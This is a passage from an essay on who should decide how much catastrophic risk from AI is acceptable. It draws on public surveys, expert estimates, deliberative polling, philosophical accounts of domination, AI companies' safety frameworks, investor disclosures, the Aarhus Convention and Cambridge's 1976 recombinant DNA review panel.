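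The respondents may not have been confused. A risk per flight isn't strictly comparable with a single gamble for the whole world, and some respondents may have been thinking of everyday AI products when they compared AI with aircraft. The 1 per cent question also included enormous benefits. As the threshold formula implies, a person can sensibly accept more risk for a larger benefit, so a survey can't find the public's limit unless respondents know what the benefit is.

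The answers about delay also depend on the benefits. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence now with a 5 per cent risk would give people an average of 1,330 more years of life. Waiting ten years for a 0.5 per cent risk would give them about 1,090, because more than a fifth would die before the launch. Someone who believed Bostrom's assumptions and cared only about living longer would therefore be wrong to wait. But respondents who chose to wait may doubt his assumptions or care about future generations.

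In *Michael Noetel*, a profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Noetel writes that he chairs Effective Altruism Australia and considers AI the most likely existential risk of the coming century. His article summarises the survey's answers without quoting the questions, whose wording could easily affect how people respond to such numbers. Other pollsters have found similar unease. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports a Lowy Institute survey in which 65 per cent of respondents held that view, up from 52 per cent in 2024. That figure doesn't measure how much risk of catastrophe they would accept.

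### How far opinions move

If people's views change easily, a vote might depend on who spoke to them last. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered matching surveys before and after the event.

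Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this makes the change look larger than it was, because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 respondents did not change their answer.

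People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the fifteen who had heard a little about it before raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Newcomers also became much more confident. Kestin and Soares take the overall link between changed estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. It could equally be a warning, because one evening had made newcomers surer about a question that divides AI researchers.

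The Harvard audience does not represent the wider public well, because people chose to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this and add that some attendees may have felt social pressure to raise their estimates. They had no comparison group and did not check whether the changes lasted. Even a lasting change in a typical audience would not show that people's estimates had become more accurate.

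A larger study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025), tested which warnings about AI would move people to act. It used eighteen messages on six themes, including jobs, children and existential risk. Each of 1,063 Americans saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

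This method only ranks messages against one another. A person might find a warning about extinction entirely convincing and still respond more strongly to one about her job. The test can't show how likely people think extinction is or how much risk they would accept. It also recorded preferences without checking whether anyone later signed a petition or wrote to a politician. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen message could change a theme's score. The mental health theme scored much worse because of a single message about an AI therapist.

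Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public to demand regulation, suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to an unprecedented disaster. This is consistent with The Argument's finding that few voters who expect extinction from AI rank it among their main concerns. On this evidence, voters are at least as likely to neglect a catastrophic risk as to panic about it.

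### How far experts disagree

The competence objection supports leaving a judgement to experts only if they would judge better than the public. Physicists clearly knew more than the public about whether the air could burn. Any one group's estimate of catastrophic risk from AI deserves much less confidence.

| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023, cited by Kestin and Soares | Human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5%, average 16.2% |
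| Forecasters with good track records, cited by Noetel | Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2% to 12% |
| AI researchers and company heads, cited by Noetel | Catastrophe from AI | 2% to 25% |
| Experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, 2025 to 2030, without new AI-specific safeguards | Average 21.5% |

Part of the spread comes from differences in the questions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that the experts in the Delphi study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Their 21.5 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the risk of extinction. They also disagreed about priorities. No risk on a list of 24 was among the top three concerns of more than 26.8 per cent of them. Noetel is the Delphi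 study's corresponding author, so the study is not fully independent of the Queensland survey.

Answers differ widely even when the question stays the same. In the 2023 survey, the average was more than three times the median because some researchers gave very high probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that respondents in different professions disagreed about whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree that they do) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged more than 3. Still, 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks.

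Safety researchers may worry more because they know more about the danger, or because worried people are more likely to become safety researchers. Engineers may worry less because they understand the systems better, or because they don't want to believe that their work is dangerous. Kahan's experiment shows that being good with numbers doesn't protect people from wanting a particular answer.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction. They think such surveys treat respondents as having privileged knowledge of the future, and conceal how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In 2024 they instead asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, compared with about 11 per cent for malicious use.

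The other 97 per cent don't necessarily dismiss the danger. A researcher could think extinction has a 5 per cent probability and still worry more about fraud. The survey had 4,260 usable responses, but only about 5 per cent of the researchers contacted completed it, and those who didn't may think differently.

O'Donovan and colleagues also compared their results with British opinion polls from 2023. Researchers were much more optimistic overall, and only 9 per cent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the public. But both groups most often chose the same three harms: disinformation, cybercrime and the use of people's data without consent. The public's view of the dangers was not obviously less sensible than the researchers'.

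How much expert disagreement matters depends on the risk a person would accept. Someone who refuses a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe reaches the same decision whether the true figure is 2 or 25 per cent. Someone willing to accept up to 10 per cent would accept the risk at 2 per cent and refuse it at 25, so their decision depends on which estimate is right.

### Whether deliberation helps

Opinion polls record what people think before they have had much reason to study a subject. In a *deliberative poll*, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then take the survey again. Some organisers also survey a control group that does not take part, to separate the effects of deliberation from those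 of the news.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) summarises earlier research on deliberation in which participants learned measurable amounts and their average opinion often changed substantially. Deliberation can also reduce political polarisation on complicated policy questions. These results need not conflict with Kahan's finding that better reasoners can be more biased, because his participants each interpreted a table without having to answer anyone who disagreed. Christiansen and Hallsson cite evidence that deliberation between people with opposing worldviews brings their factual beliefs closer together.

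Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy, describes a controlled deliberative poll about using AI to help resettle refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. After learning about each use, participants were more supportive overall of using AI in such decisions. The Harvard audience became more worried about AI, so there is no sign that learning about AI pushes people in one direction. However, the two events differed in almost everything else, including the kind of AI people discussed.

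The effects also vary between issues. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that opinions in control groups consistently converged, while opinions among people who deliberated sometimes converged and sometimes moved apart. The researchers also analysed 6,232 statements from an event with 617 participants in 116 groups. When members expressed support for a proposal, the group's opinion tended to move towards it. This link was stronger when they gave good reasons, but no stronger when their arguments were new.

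This is encouraging because it suggests that participants responded to reasons as well as to enthusiasm. But the link is a correlation, and members of a group already starting to favor a proposal may have argued for it more often and better. A well-reasoned argument can also be wrong, especially about an event that has never happened.

None of these studies tested whether deliberation improves estimates of catastrophic risk. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025 with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, also used control groups. But it dealt with a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions, not with AI that might kill millions of people. Estimates of extinction risk would be hard to test in any case, because nobody could score them.

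### Which judgements to leave to experts

The competence objection is strongest when experts can measure a risk and learn from their mistakes. They can find out how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, how often a valve fails or whether a food makes people ill. Once they have done this and agree on the answer, there is little reason to vote on it, though a hearing could still expose mistakes.

The evidence about an unprecedented disaster may be consistent with a wide range of probabilities. Experts should say what that range is, but Christiansen and Hallsson hold that choosing a figure within it is not a scientific task. In their hypothetical example, the evidence is consistent both with gun control preventing deaths and with it not preventing them, so a government could legitimately adopt gun control or reject it. By the same reasoning, if the evidence is consistent with probabilities of both 1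 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, a government could legitimately act on either figure.

But somebody has to choose, and a sensible choice depends partly on which mistake would be worse. The public has at least as good a claim as the experts to judge that, because it is a question about acceptable risk.

The Queensland survey suggests that people's answers to such questions depend on what they expect to gain. Anyone who asks these questions should therefore explain the technology's benefits, who would receive them and what would happen without it. A deliberative panel is better suited to this than a short survey or an evening with an advocate.

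Such a panel would not need to estimate any probability. After hearing from the firm and its critics, the members could agree, for example, to accept a risk of up to 1 in 10,000, and leave independent scientists to judge whether the project met that limit. But if the scientists put the risk somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, they could not say whether the project met the limit. The panel would then have to decide how sure the scientists must be that it did before the project could start.

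## Private firms and the people who never use their products

A government can ask a panel how much risk to accept and write the answer into law, but until it does, a private firm can ignore the panel. People who never use the firm's products have the least power to press it themselves, because they have no dealings with it.

### Citizens, customers and non-users

A state can tax its citizens and imprison them, but in a democracy they can vote its leaders out and challenge its decisions in court. A firm's customers can't vote on its directors, but they chose to deal with the firm, and they can enforce their contracts or take their money elsewhere. People who never use the firm's products didn't choose it, have no contract with it and have no spending to withdraw.

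| | Citizen and state | Customer and firm | Non-user and firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on who is in charge | Yes, in a democracy | No | No |
| Contract | No | Yes | No |
| Way out | Emigration, often at great cost | Stop buying | None |
| Means of pressure | Votes, protest and the courts | Money, and lawsuits over the contract | Protest, and lawsuits that mostly follow the harm |

Leaving protects customers from a bad product better than from a catastrophic one. In the numerical example, a customer who left would lose her 1 in 2,000 chance of being saved but keep her 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed. Her only advantage over people who never used the product is that the firm would lose revenue when she left.

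In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Taming Economic Power* (2024), the philosopher Thomas Christiano explains why markets often give the least power to the people with the most at stake. He thinks a person's say in a deal should be proportional to her stake in it. But whoever can more easily walk away has more bargaining power, so an employer usually has more power over wages than a worker who needs the job. Unions help because an employer who refuses their terms has to do without many workers at once.

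Non-users have less bargaining power than workers, who can withhold their labour if they and their employer fail to agree. A firm can go ahead with its project without non-users' agreement, and they would have nothing to withhold even if they formed a union. They therefore need some other source of power, such as regulation.

### Danger at someone else's discretion

In December 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a man named O'Polka. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his wife said. In March 2020 cleaners at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that contractors had sent them, without warning, into rooms that people with coronavirus had used, while the company had taken great care to inform and protect its technology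 and finance staff. "So who guarantees my safety?" asked a cleaner named Carrion, who had been through something similar at Citigroup.

The car missed the boy and Carrion did not catch the virus, but Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue in *Dominating Risk Impositions* that the companies still wronged them by subjecting them to *domination*. In political philosophy, a person is dominated if someone else has the power to interfere with her at will, whether or not he uses it. The standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The man is still unfree because the master could change his mind at any time.

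Their account draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who considers power dominating when its holder can use it at will and with impunity. Maheshwari and Nyholm think imposing a risk can be dominating in this sense when the exposed person depends on the imposer for her safety and has no control over his decision. In Chandler, the companies decided whether to run the tests. They had moved their testing from states such as California to Arizona, where the safety rules were looser, and no rule there required anyone to consult the residents. O'Polka could keep his son indoors or go out and protest, but he had no say in whether the cars came back.

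This directly challenges the view that fair consideration is enough. A firm that weighed every non-user's interests perfectly would resemble the kind master, since non-users would be safe only as long as the firm's judgement stayed good. Carrion asked about assurance, and the company could not have answered her by calculating more accurately. Her case also suggests that a contract gives little protection to someone who can't afford to leave. The Amazon cleaners kept working in risky conditions because they feared for their jobs.

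One objection is that the argument condemns too much. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park puts strangers at slight risk without asking them, and drivers endanger one another. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination counts against an act but doesn't always outweigh its benefits. That is reasonable, but it lets the firm answer that 1,000 lives outweigh a little domination. A stronger reply might be that drivers must obey traffic laws that other road users helped to make through elections, and can lose their licences for breaking them, so they cannot exercise power over one another at will or with impunity.

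The argument is also hard to apply to children. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of two healthy embryos to make them resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. The philosopher Julian Savulescu called the experiment "monstrous" because it exposed healthy babies to a risk of cancer and other genetic problems. Pettit's theory concerns relations between adults, so it does not obviously explain what was wrong with the experiment. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that some other duty, perhaps one of care, may explain such cases. The same would apply to the millions of children a catastrophe could kill.

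Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies the power of AI companies, shares the worry about unchecked power but rejects this idea of freedom. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022), he argues that removing every possibility of domination is neither feasible nor desirable, and that people should instead try to reduce the risk of wrongful interference. This seems right for catastrophic technology, since any government strong enough to stop a dangerous project could also abuse that strength.

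### Would regulation, contestation or a vote be a cure?

Paying people for a risk does not end domination, because whoever pays them can still have unchecked power over them. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest giving people a role in the decision, a chance to contest it and institutions that check those who impose risks, but they do not specify how these arrangements should be designed.

Regulation can help most directly, because a regulator that can refuse permission and punish violations stops a firm from acting at will or with impunity. But Arizona had regulators too, and the state attracted the car companies by requiring little of them. When officials can relax the rules to please an industry, residents depend on the officials' goodwill as well as the firm's. A regulator therefore solves the problem only if the people at risk have some control over it.

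A right to contest the decision suits people whose objections a majority does not share. Residents of a village next to a plant could demand an answer about evacuation even if the rest of the country were not interested. This right limits the firm's power only if someone independent can uphold the objection, because otherwise the firm can reply and then proceed as planned.

Voting gives each person only a tiny share of control, and a majority could repeatedly endanger the same village. Non-users could in turn dominate customers by voting down a life-saving product without giving a reason. An individual veto would give a single person that power.

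The best remedy is probably a regulator that can say no, must hear objections, and is run by people whom elected politicians can replace. But this would leave a large gap, because even strict regulators in Arizona would answer to Arizonans, while the people who never use the firm's products may live anywhere.

### Whether firms govern

Someone could accept all this about states but deny that it applies to firms. Firms pass no laws, and they give orders only to their own workers, not to the non-users they endanger.

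In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) starts from power, a wider idea than government. One agent has power over another if it can significantly affect her life and she cannot do the same in return. The power is greater if it affects her more deeply, covers more of her life or extends to more people, and Lazar counts exposing her to risk as a way of affecting her. He asks three questions about anyone who holds power: what they use it for, how they use it and whether they are the right people to have it. A good purpose answers the first question but leaves the other two open.

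Lazar's example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Phone apps could warn people that they had been near someone infectious, but the apps worked properly only with Bluetooth software that Google and Apple had written. To protect privacy, the two companies chose a design that kept no central record of contacts, so it could not help human contact tracers. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that they decided for everyone when the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democracies. The decision also affected people without smartphones, since they could catch the virus too.

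The objection still has some force against Lazar. He defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works, and he reserves his strictest standards for power that both governs and has high stakes. Google and Apple governed in this sense, because they set rules that app makers had to follow. The firm in the numerical example sets no rules for non-users, so it meets only the high-stakes condition.

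But he also holds that all power over others requires an answer to the three questions, and a more demanding answer when more is at stake. Few states have ever held a power as great as the power to cause human extinction. It would be odd if a company needed public authority to set the terms of a phone app but not to risk everyone's life. The objection does limit the claim. Non-users can claim a say in the decision to endanger them, but they have no obvious right to elect a firm's directors or set its wages, because a firm is not a government.

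Lazar accepts that a good enough end can justify using power without authority, provided that nobody could achieve something comparable by less objectionable means. A firm with the only cure for a spreading plague might meet this condition, but its case would be harder to make if it could hold a hearing first and still save most of the lives.

Lazar adds that authority has to be public. Suppose a town secretly appoints 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick something up, she has no way of knowing that he is entitled to give the order, and Lazar doubts that the town has given him any authority. On this view, a firm could not answer its critics by pointing to a confidential understanding with officials.

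### A say inside the company

The all-affected principle applies to decisions by companies as well as states. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's volume, the philosopher Carol Gould uses it to supplement another principle, that people engaged in a common activity should run it together as equals. Workers should therefore share in managing their firm, and outsiders should have what she calls democratic input when a decision could seriously affect their ability to secure their basic human rights. People whom a company's project might kill surely qualify, even if they never use its products.

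Gould thinks managers must hear from the distant people a decision will affect to meet this requirement, and that imagining the effects on them is not enough. She would give outsiders full rights to participate or be represented if they can expect to be affected more than the people deciding. The requirement would also apply to worker-owned firms, which is sensible because a nuclear company's workers might be more eager than its shareholders to keep a risky plant open if their jobs depended on it.

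Terry Macdonald, in the same volume, doubts the value of including affected people in a company's own decision-making bodies. Being included in a body gives someone power only if that body can advance her interests and enough of its other members share them. Companies usually don't meet these conditions, and Macdonald argues that this is a key reason why consulting local communities so often produces "little more than public relations window dressing". People who want stricter environmental standards may gain more by joining like-minded outsiders in a new regulatory body that can press the company to comply.

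Macdonald's advice seems to serve the firm's non-users better than a seat on the board would. The other directors could outvote one who spoke for non-users at every meeting, and the firm is badly placed to judge impartially between its own estimate and its critics'. But a regulator often sees a project only once the design is finished, and Hansson objected to asking for consent at the end for the same reason. A representative inside the firm could at least learn of the plans while the firm could still change them.

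### How separate decisions add up

The discussion so far has been about a single firm. When several firms each decide for themselves, the danger to non-users can grow even if every firm keeps its risk within a limit that sounds modest.

Suppose each release of a new AI model has a probability *p* of causing human extinction, and the risks are independent. The chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 2 per cent, the level that Aaronson said he might accept, the chance of survival is 50.3 per cent after 34 releases and 49.3 per cent after 35.

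| Risk per release | Survival after 10 | Survival after 35 | Survival after 100 | Releases until survival falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 49% | 13% | 35 |
| 1% | 90% | 70% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 693 |

If twelve companies each released three models a year, they would pass 35 releases within the first year. Keeping the total risk over 35 releases to 2 per cent would limit each release to a risk of about 1 in 1,700. Somebody would have to divide that allowance among the companies, and no company can do so alone.

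The assumption of independence matters. At Trinity, the chance of igniting the atmosphere reflected ignorance about a fixed fact, so one safe explosion was strong evidence that a similar one would be safe too. If the 2 per cent risk came entirely from such ignorance, 35 releases would be no more dangerous than one. AI models probably fall between this case and full independence. A safe release is some evidence about the next model, but the next model is usually more capable, and its added capability brings new danger.

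Independent decisions cause a second problem, known as the *unilateralist's curse*. Imagine ten firms considering a project that really is too dangerous. Each assesses it separately and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65 per cent.

Even if none of the firms is reckless, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, and it is likely to be the one that has made a mistake.

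If the project needed the approval of six of the ten firms, the chance of a wrong decision would fall to about 1 in 6,800. Requiring all ten to approve would reduce it further, but would also make safe projects more likely to be blocked. If each firm had a 10 per cent chance of rejecting a safe project, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them blocked it. Giving every individual a veto would create the same problem on a much larger scale.

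A vote among firms works this well only if they make their mistakes independently. Firms that use the same tests, hire from the same universities and hope for the same profits will often be wrong together. If all ten always erred together, the chance of a wrong decision would be 10 per cent under any voting rule. Non-users might be wrong too, but they would not share the firms' financial reasons for optimism.

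### "If we don't, someone else will"

A company may accept all of this and still argue that holding back would achieve nothing, because a rival would build the same technology less carefully. Häggström lists this reasoning among several likely motives in the AI industry and quotes Sam Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible".

The argument is sometimes sound. Suppose a careless rival would certainly build a technology with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a careful firm could build it with a 2 per cent risk. If the careful firm's entry makes the rival withdraw, the risk falls from 5 to 2 per cent. But if both firms build it and the risks are independent, the total risk rises to 6.9 per cent. The careful firm therefore makes the world safer only if its entry has more than about a 39 per cent chance of making the rival withdraw. If the rival had only an even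 chance of building the technology to begin with, the chance of making it withdraw would have to exceed about 80 per cent.

Rivals in the industry have shown little sign of withdrawing. DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. As Häggström recounts, OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. Each newcomer could claim to be the responsible one, and the result was four competitors. Still, a careful company can influence the others by example. When one firm publishes a strict commitment, its rivals have a harder time calling the same commitment impractical.

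Some companies have written the argument into their safety policies. Anthropic wrote in the version of its policy in force from May 2025 that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, since "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's policy had a similar clause. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Each company could point to the others to justify an increase that looked small, while the total risk kept growing.

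Häggström thinks the motive explains the companies' behaviour without excusing it. He compares them to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting but all would do better by cooperating. He wants strict regulation in the United States, followed by binding international agreements. To the objection that China would carry on anyway, he answers that Chinese leaders are unlikely to want to destroy the world any more than American leaders do. They might, however, think the risk is smaller. The defence is therefore strongest where no common rule is possible, and a company that relies on it has good reason to support such a rule.

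Even a sound version of this argument would answer only the first of Lazar's three questions. It might show that people are safer if the careful firm goes ahead, but not that the firm is entitled to decide this for them.

### What AI companies put in writing

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would manage catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks that had appeared against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

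The companies did especially badly on risk tolerance. OpenAI's definition of severe harm started at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion of damage. But none of the companies gave the probability of such harm that it would accept, so a non-user who read all twelve documents could not find out whether a company would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing her or a 1 in 50 chance.

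No company documented a process for choosing its risk tolerance either. Every company except Google DeepMind scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on it. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums, neither of which involves asking the people at risk.

The scores measure only what companies have promised in these documents. A company may take precautions it hasn't published, or it may fail to keep its promises, as xAI did when it released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework required. The grading also involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

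The companies keep changing these documents. Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version in February 2026, so its 34 per cent and the clause about rivals apply to the earlier version. Revisions can weaken a policy. xAI's final version dropped specific capability thresholds that were in its draft, and Stelling and colleagues found other commitments that had weakened without a clear explanation. A promise that a company can revise alone gives non-users little protection, even when the current wording is good.

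### What companies tell investors

Publicly traded American companies are legally required to tell investors about *material* risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Some people argue that this also protects the public, because harm to others eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Whose Risks Count?* They collected 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, they could compare what a company involved had disclosed before and after. In half of these, the company had not disclosed that type of risk at either point.

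The results depended heavily on who was harmed. Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67 per cent of system failures, such as crashes, errors and security breaches, but in only 2 per cent of what the researchers call social system harms, which damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. For example, filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had covered the type of risk involved when the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent.

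A company that discloses many types of risk will cover more incidents by luck, so the researchers checked whether this could explain the gap. They shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within a year and counted how many the company would have disclosed in advance. By chance, companies would have disclosed 54 per cent of system failures and 29 per cent of social system harms. They actually disclosed 62 per cent and 1 per cent.

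Allmendinger and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that nobody can make the company pay. Someone whose privacy a company violates can complain or sue, but a harm to society at large rarely gives any one person a claim. The share of system failures missing from filings fell from 61 per cent in 2016–19 to 19 per cent in 2024–26. The share of social system harms missing from filings was 99 per cent before 2024 and has been 96 per cent since.

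The study covers harms that have already happened, none of them catastrophic. An investor would care about a disaster that destroyed the company, but she can lose no more than the value of her shares. Her calculations could therefore leave out the harm to non-users, just as they left out the Turkish news sites. The matching also favored the companies, because it counted a general warning about a type of risk as disclosure. The study left out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

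One remedy is *double materiality*, under which companies must also report risks to other people, even those that may never cost the company money. Better disclosure would not give non-users a say, but it would let them know what to object to. It may also make companies more careful. The researchers cite evidence that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

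### What Anthropic's head proposes

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has told CBS that no one elected him. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". When CBS asked him that month whether he would hand the technology over to the government, he said he feared that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. He preferred some form of joint oversight by several democracies, which he said would be "the work of years".

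Obsolete, a site critical of the AI industry, replied that a democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build such systems at all. Companies have asked the public how their models should behave, but they decide for themselves what to do with the answers. The site also noted that Amodei thinks extremely powerful AI may arrive as soon as 2027, so oversight that takes years to arrange could come too late.

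The criticism about timing is hard to answer. Amodei's fear of a single government is reasonable, and anyone who worries about domination should share it. But until the joint oversight he proposes exists, the companies make the decisions, and the public has a say only if the companies are willing to listen. That falls short of the assured power that a voice requires. Obsolete is less convincing when it asserts that no public would vote to build the technology. In the Queensland survey, half of Australians would refuse a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for large benefits, so a real vote could go either way.

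Companies could in principle restrain one another by agreeing on limits that none of them would pass without adequate safeguards. This would reduce the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic company could no longer go ahead on its own judgement. It would also weaken the excuse that a rival will go ahead anyway. But if the companies alone set the limits and judged the safeguards, they would still be choosing everyone else's level of risk.

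## What happened when people at risk were given a say

Governments have sometimes given the people at risk a say in such decisions, and at least one AI company has tried this on a small scale. Some participants could only comment, while others could block a project.

A common way to compare such arrangements is the "ladder" of participation that Sherry Arnstein, a former American government adviser, published in 1969. On its two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials only try to win people round. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people may speak, but nobody has to act on what they say. Arnstein called this tokenism. People share in the decision or make it themselves only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Tickner (2001), in *Democratic Participation*, quotes her description of participation without power as "an empty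 and frustrating process for the powerless". The ladder ranks only power, so people on a high rung can still decide badly.

### A right to be heard under the Aarhus Convention

In 1998 European governments signed a treaty at Aarhus in Denmark that gives people a right to take part in environmental decisions. It binds governments, but it also affects private companies through permits. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor, an oil refinery or a repository for radioactive waste needs permission from a public authority, which must hear the public before it decides. The company itself has few obligations under the treaty, though governments should encourage it, where appropriate, to talk to the people concerned before it applies.

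*Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2005), the text published by Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office, requires the authority to involve people early, "when all options are open", and to show them the relevant documents, including an outline of the main alternatives the applicant studied. People may then submit any comments they consider relevant, in writing or, where appropriate, at a hearing. The authority must take "due account" of the outcome and publish its decision with reasons. Members of the public with a sufficient interest can challenge the decision before a court or another independent body.

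An authority must weigh objections to take due account of them, but the committee that monitors the treaty has confirmed that this duty gives local people no veto. Suppose the firm in the numerical example needed such a permit. Non-users could submit the critics' estimate of 1 in 1,000, and an authority that ignored it would risk losing in court. But the authority could still grant the permit if it gave its reasons for believing the firm's figure of 1 in 100,000.

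Foreigners have these rights too, because the treaty forbids discrimination by citizenship, nationality or domicile. In 2017 the monitoring committee found that Britain had not given people in Germany a reasonable chance to learn about the planned Hinkley Point C nuclear plant and take part in the decision. Construction had already begun by then, and it continued after the finding.

A common complaint is that people are consulted too late. The guide to the treaty's case law by the European Environmental Bureau (2026), a network of campaign groups, has a section on participation that began after construction had started or finished. Tickner likewise found that American agencies often consulted people too late to matter, or to legitimise decisions already made.

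The treaty also has gaps. Governments may exempt projects that serve national defence, so it would not have guaranteed anyone a hearing on the Trinity test. And if a company needs no permit, the authority has no decision to consult the public about. An AI company would need a permit to build a large gas-fired power station for its data centre, so people could object to the smoke, but the treaty would give them no right to object to the model the company trained there.

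### Nine residents and recombinant DNA

In February 1976 Harvard placed a brief notice in the classified pages of a Cambridge newspaper about a public meeting on "renovating" some laboratory space. The notice did not mention that the university planned to use the space for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Few people came, according to Scheffler (2025) in *Asilomar Goes Underground*. But some Harvard biologists thought engineered microbes might escape, and when a local paper reported their worries, Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings.

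The council voted 5 to 4 on 7 July for a three-month "good faith" pause on the more dangerous experiments, according to *Current Opinion* by Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists critical of the research. The council also set up a review panel. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He did not want a mixture of supporters and opponents, because they would compete to sway the neutral members. He did not want scientists either, because their disagreement was the only reason the city was involved, and he thought few of them would have an open mind.

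Sullivan instead picked nine residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. At least one member was already familiar with the argument. Scheffler describes that member, the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, as aligned with Science for the People.

The panel could only advise, and only on whether research at the proposed level of containment might harm public health within the city. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, its members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. They agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder.

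Vellucci still wanted a complete ban. The council rejected his amendment and then passed the panel's proposals 9 to 0, with Vellucci voting in favour, according to The Harvard Crimson's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) prohibited the most hazardous class of experiments. It required laboratories to train their staff, report unusual illnesses among them and put a community representative on their safety committees. A laboratory that broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

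The NIH guidelines bound researchers who received federal grants, and private firms generally received none. In 1981 the city council voted 8 to 1 to extend the city's rules to private firms and, as The Harvard Crimson reported, made them share the cost of enforcement. The following year a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company's president then sampled water from the sewers and answered questions from city officials.

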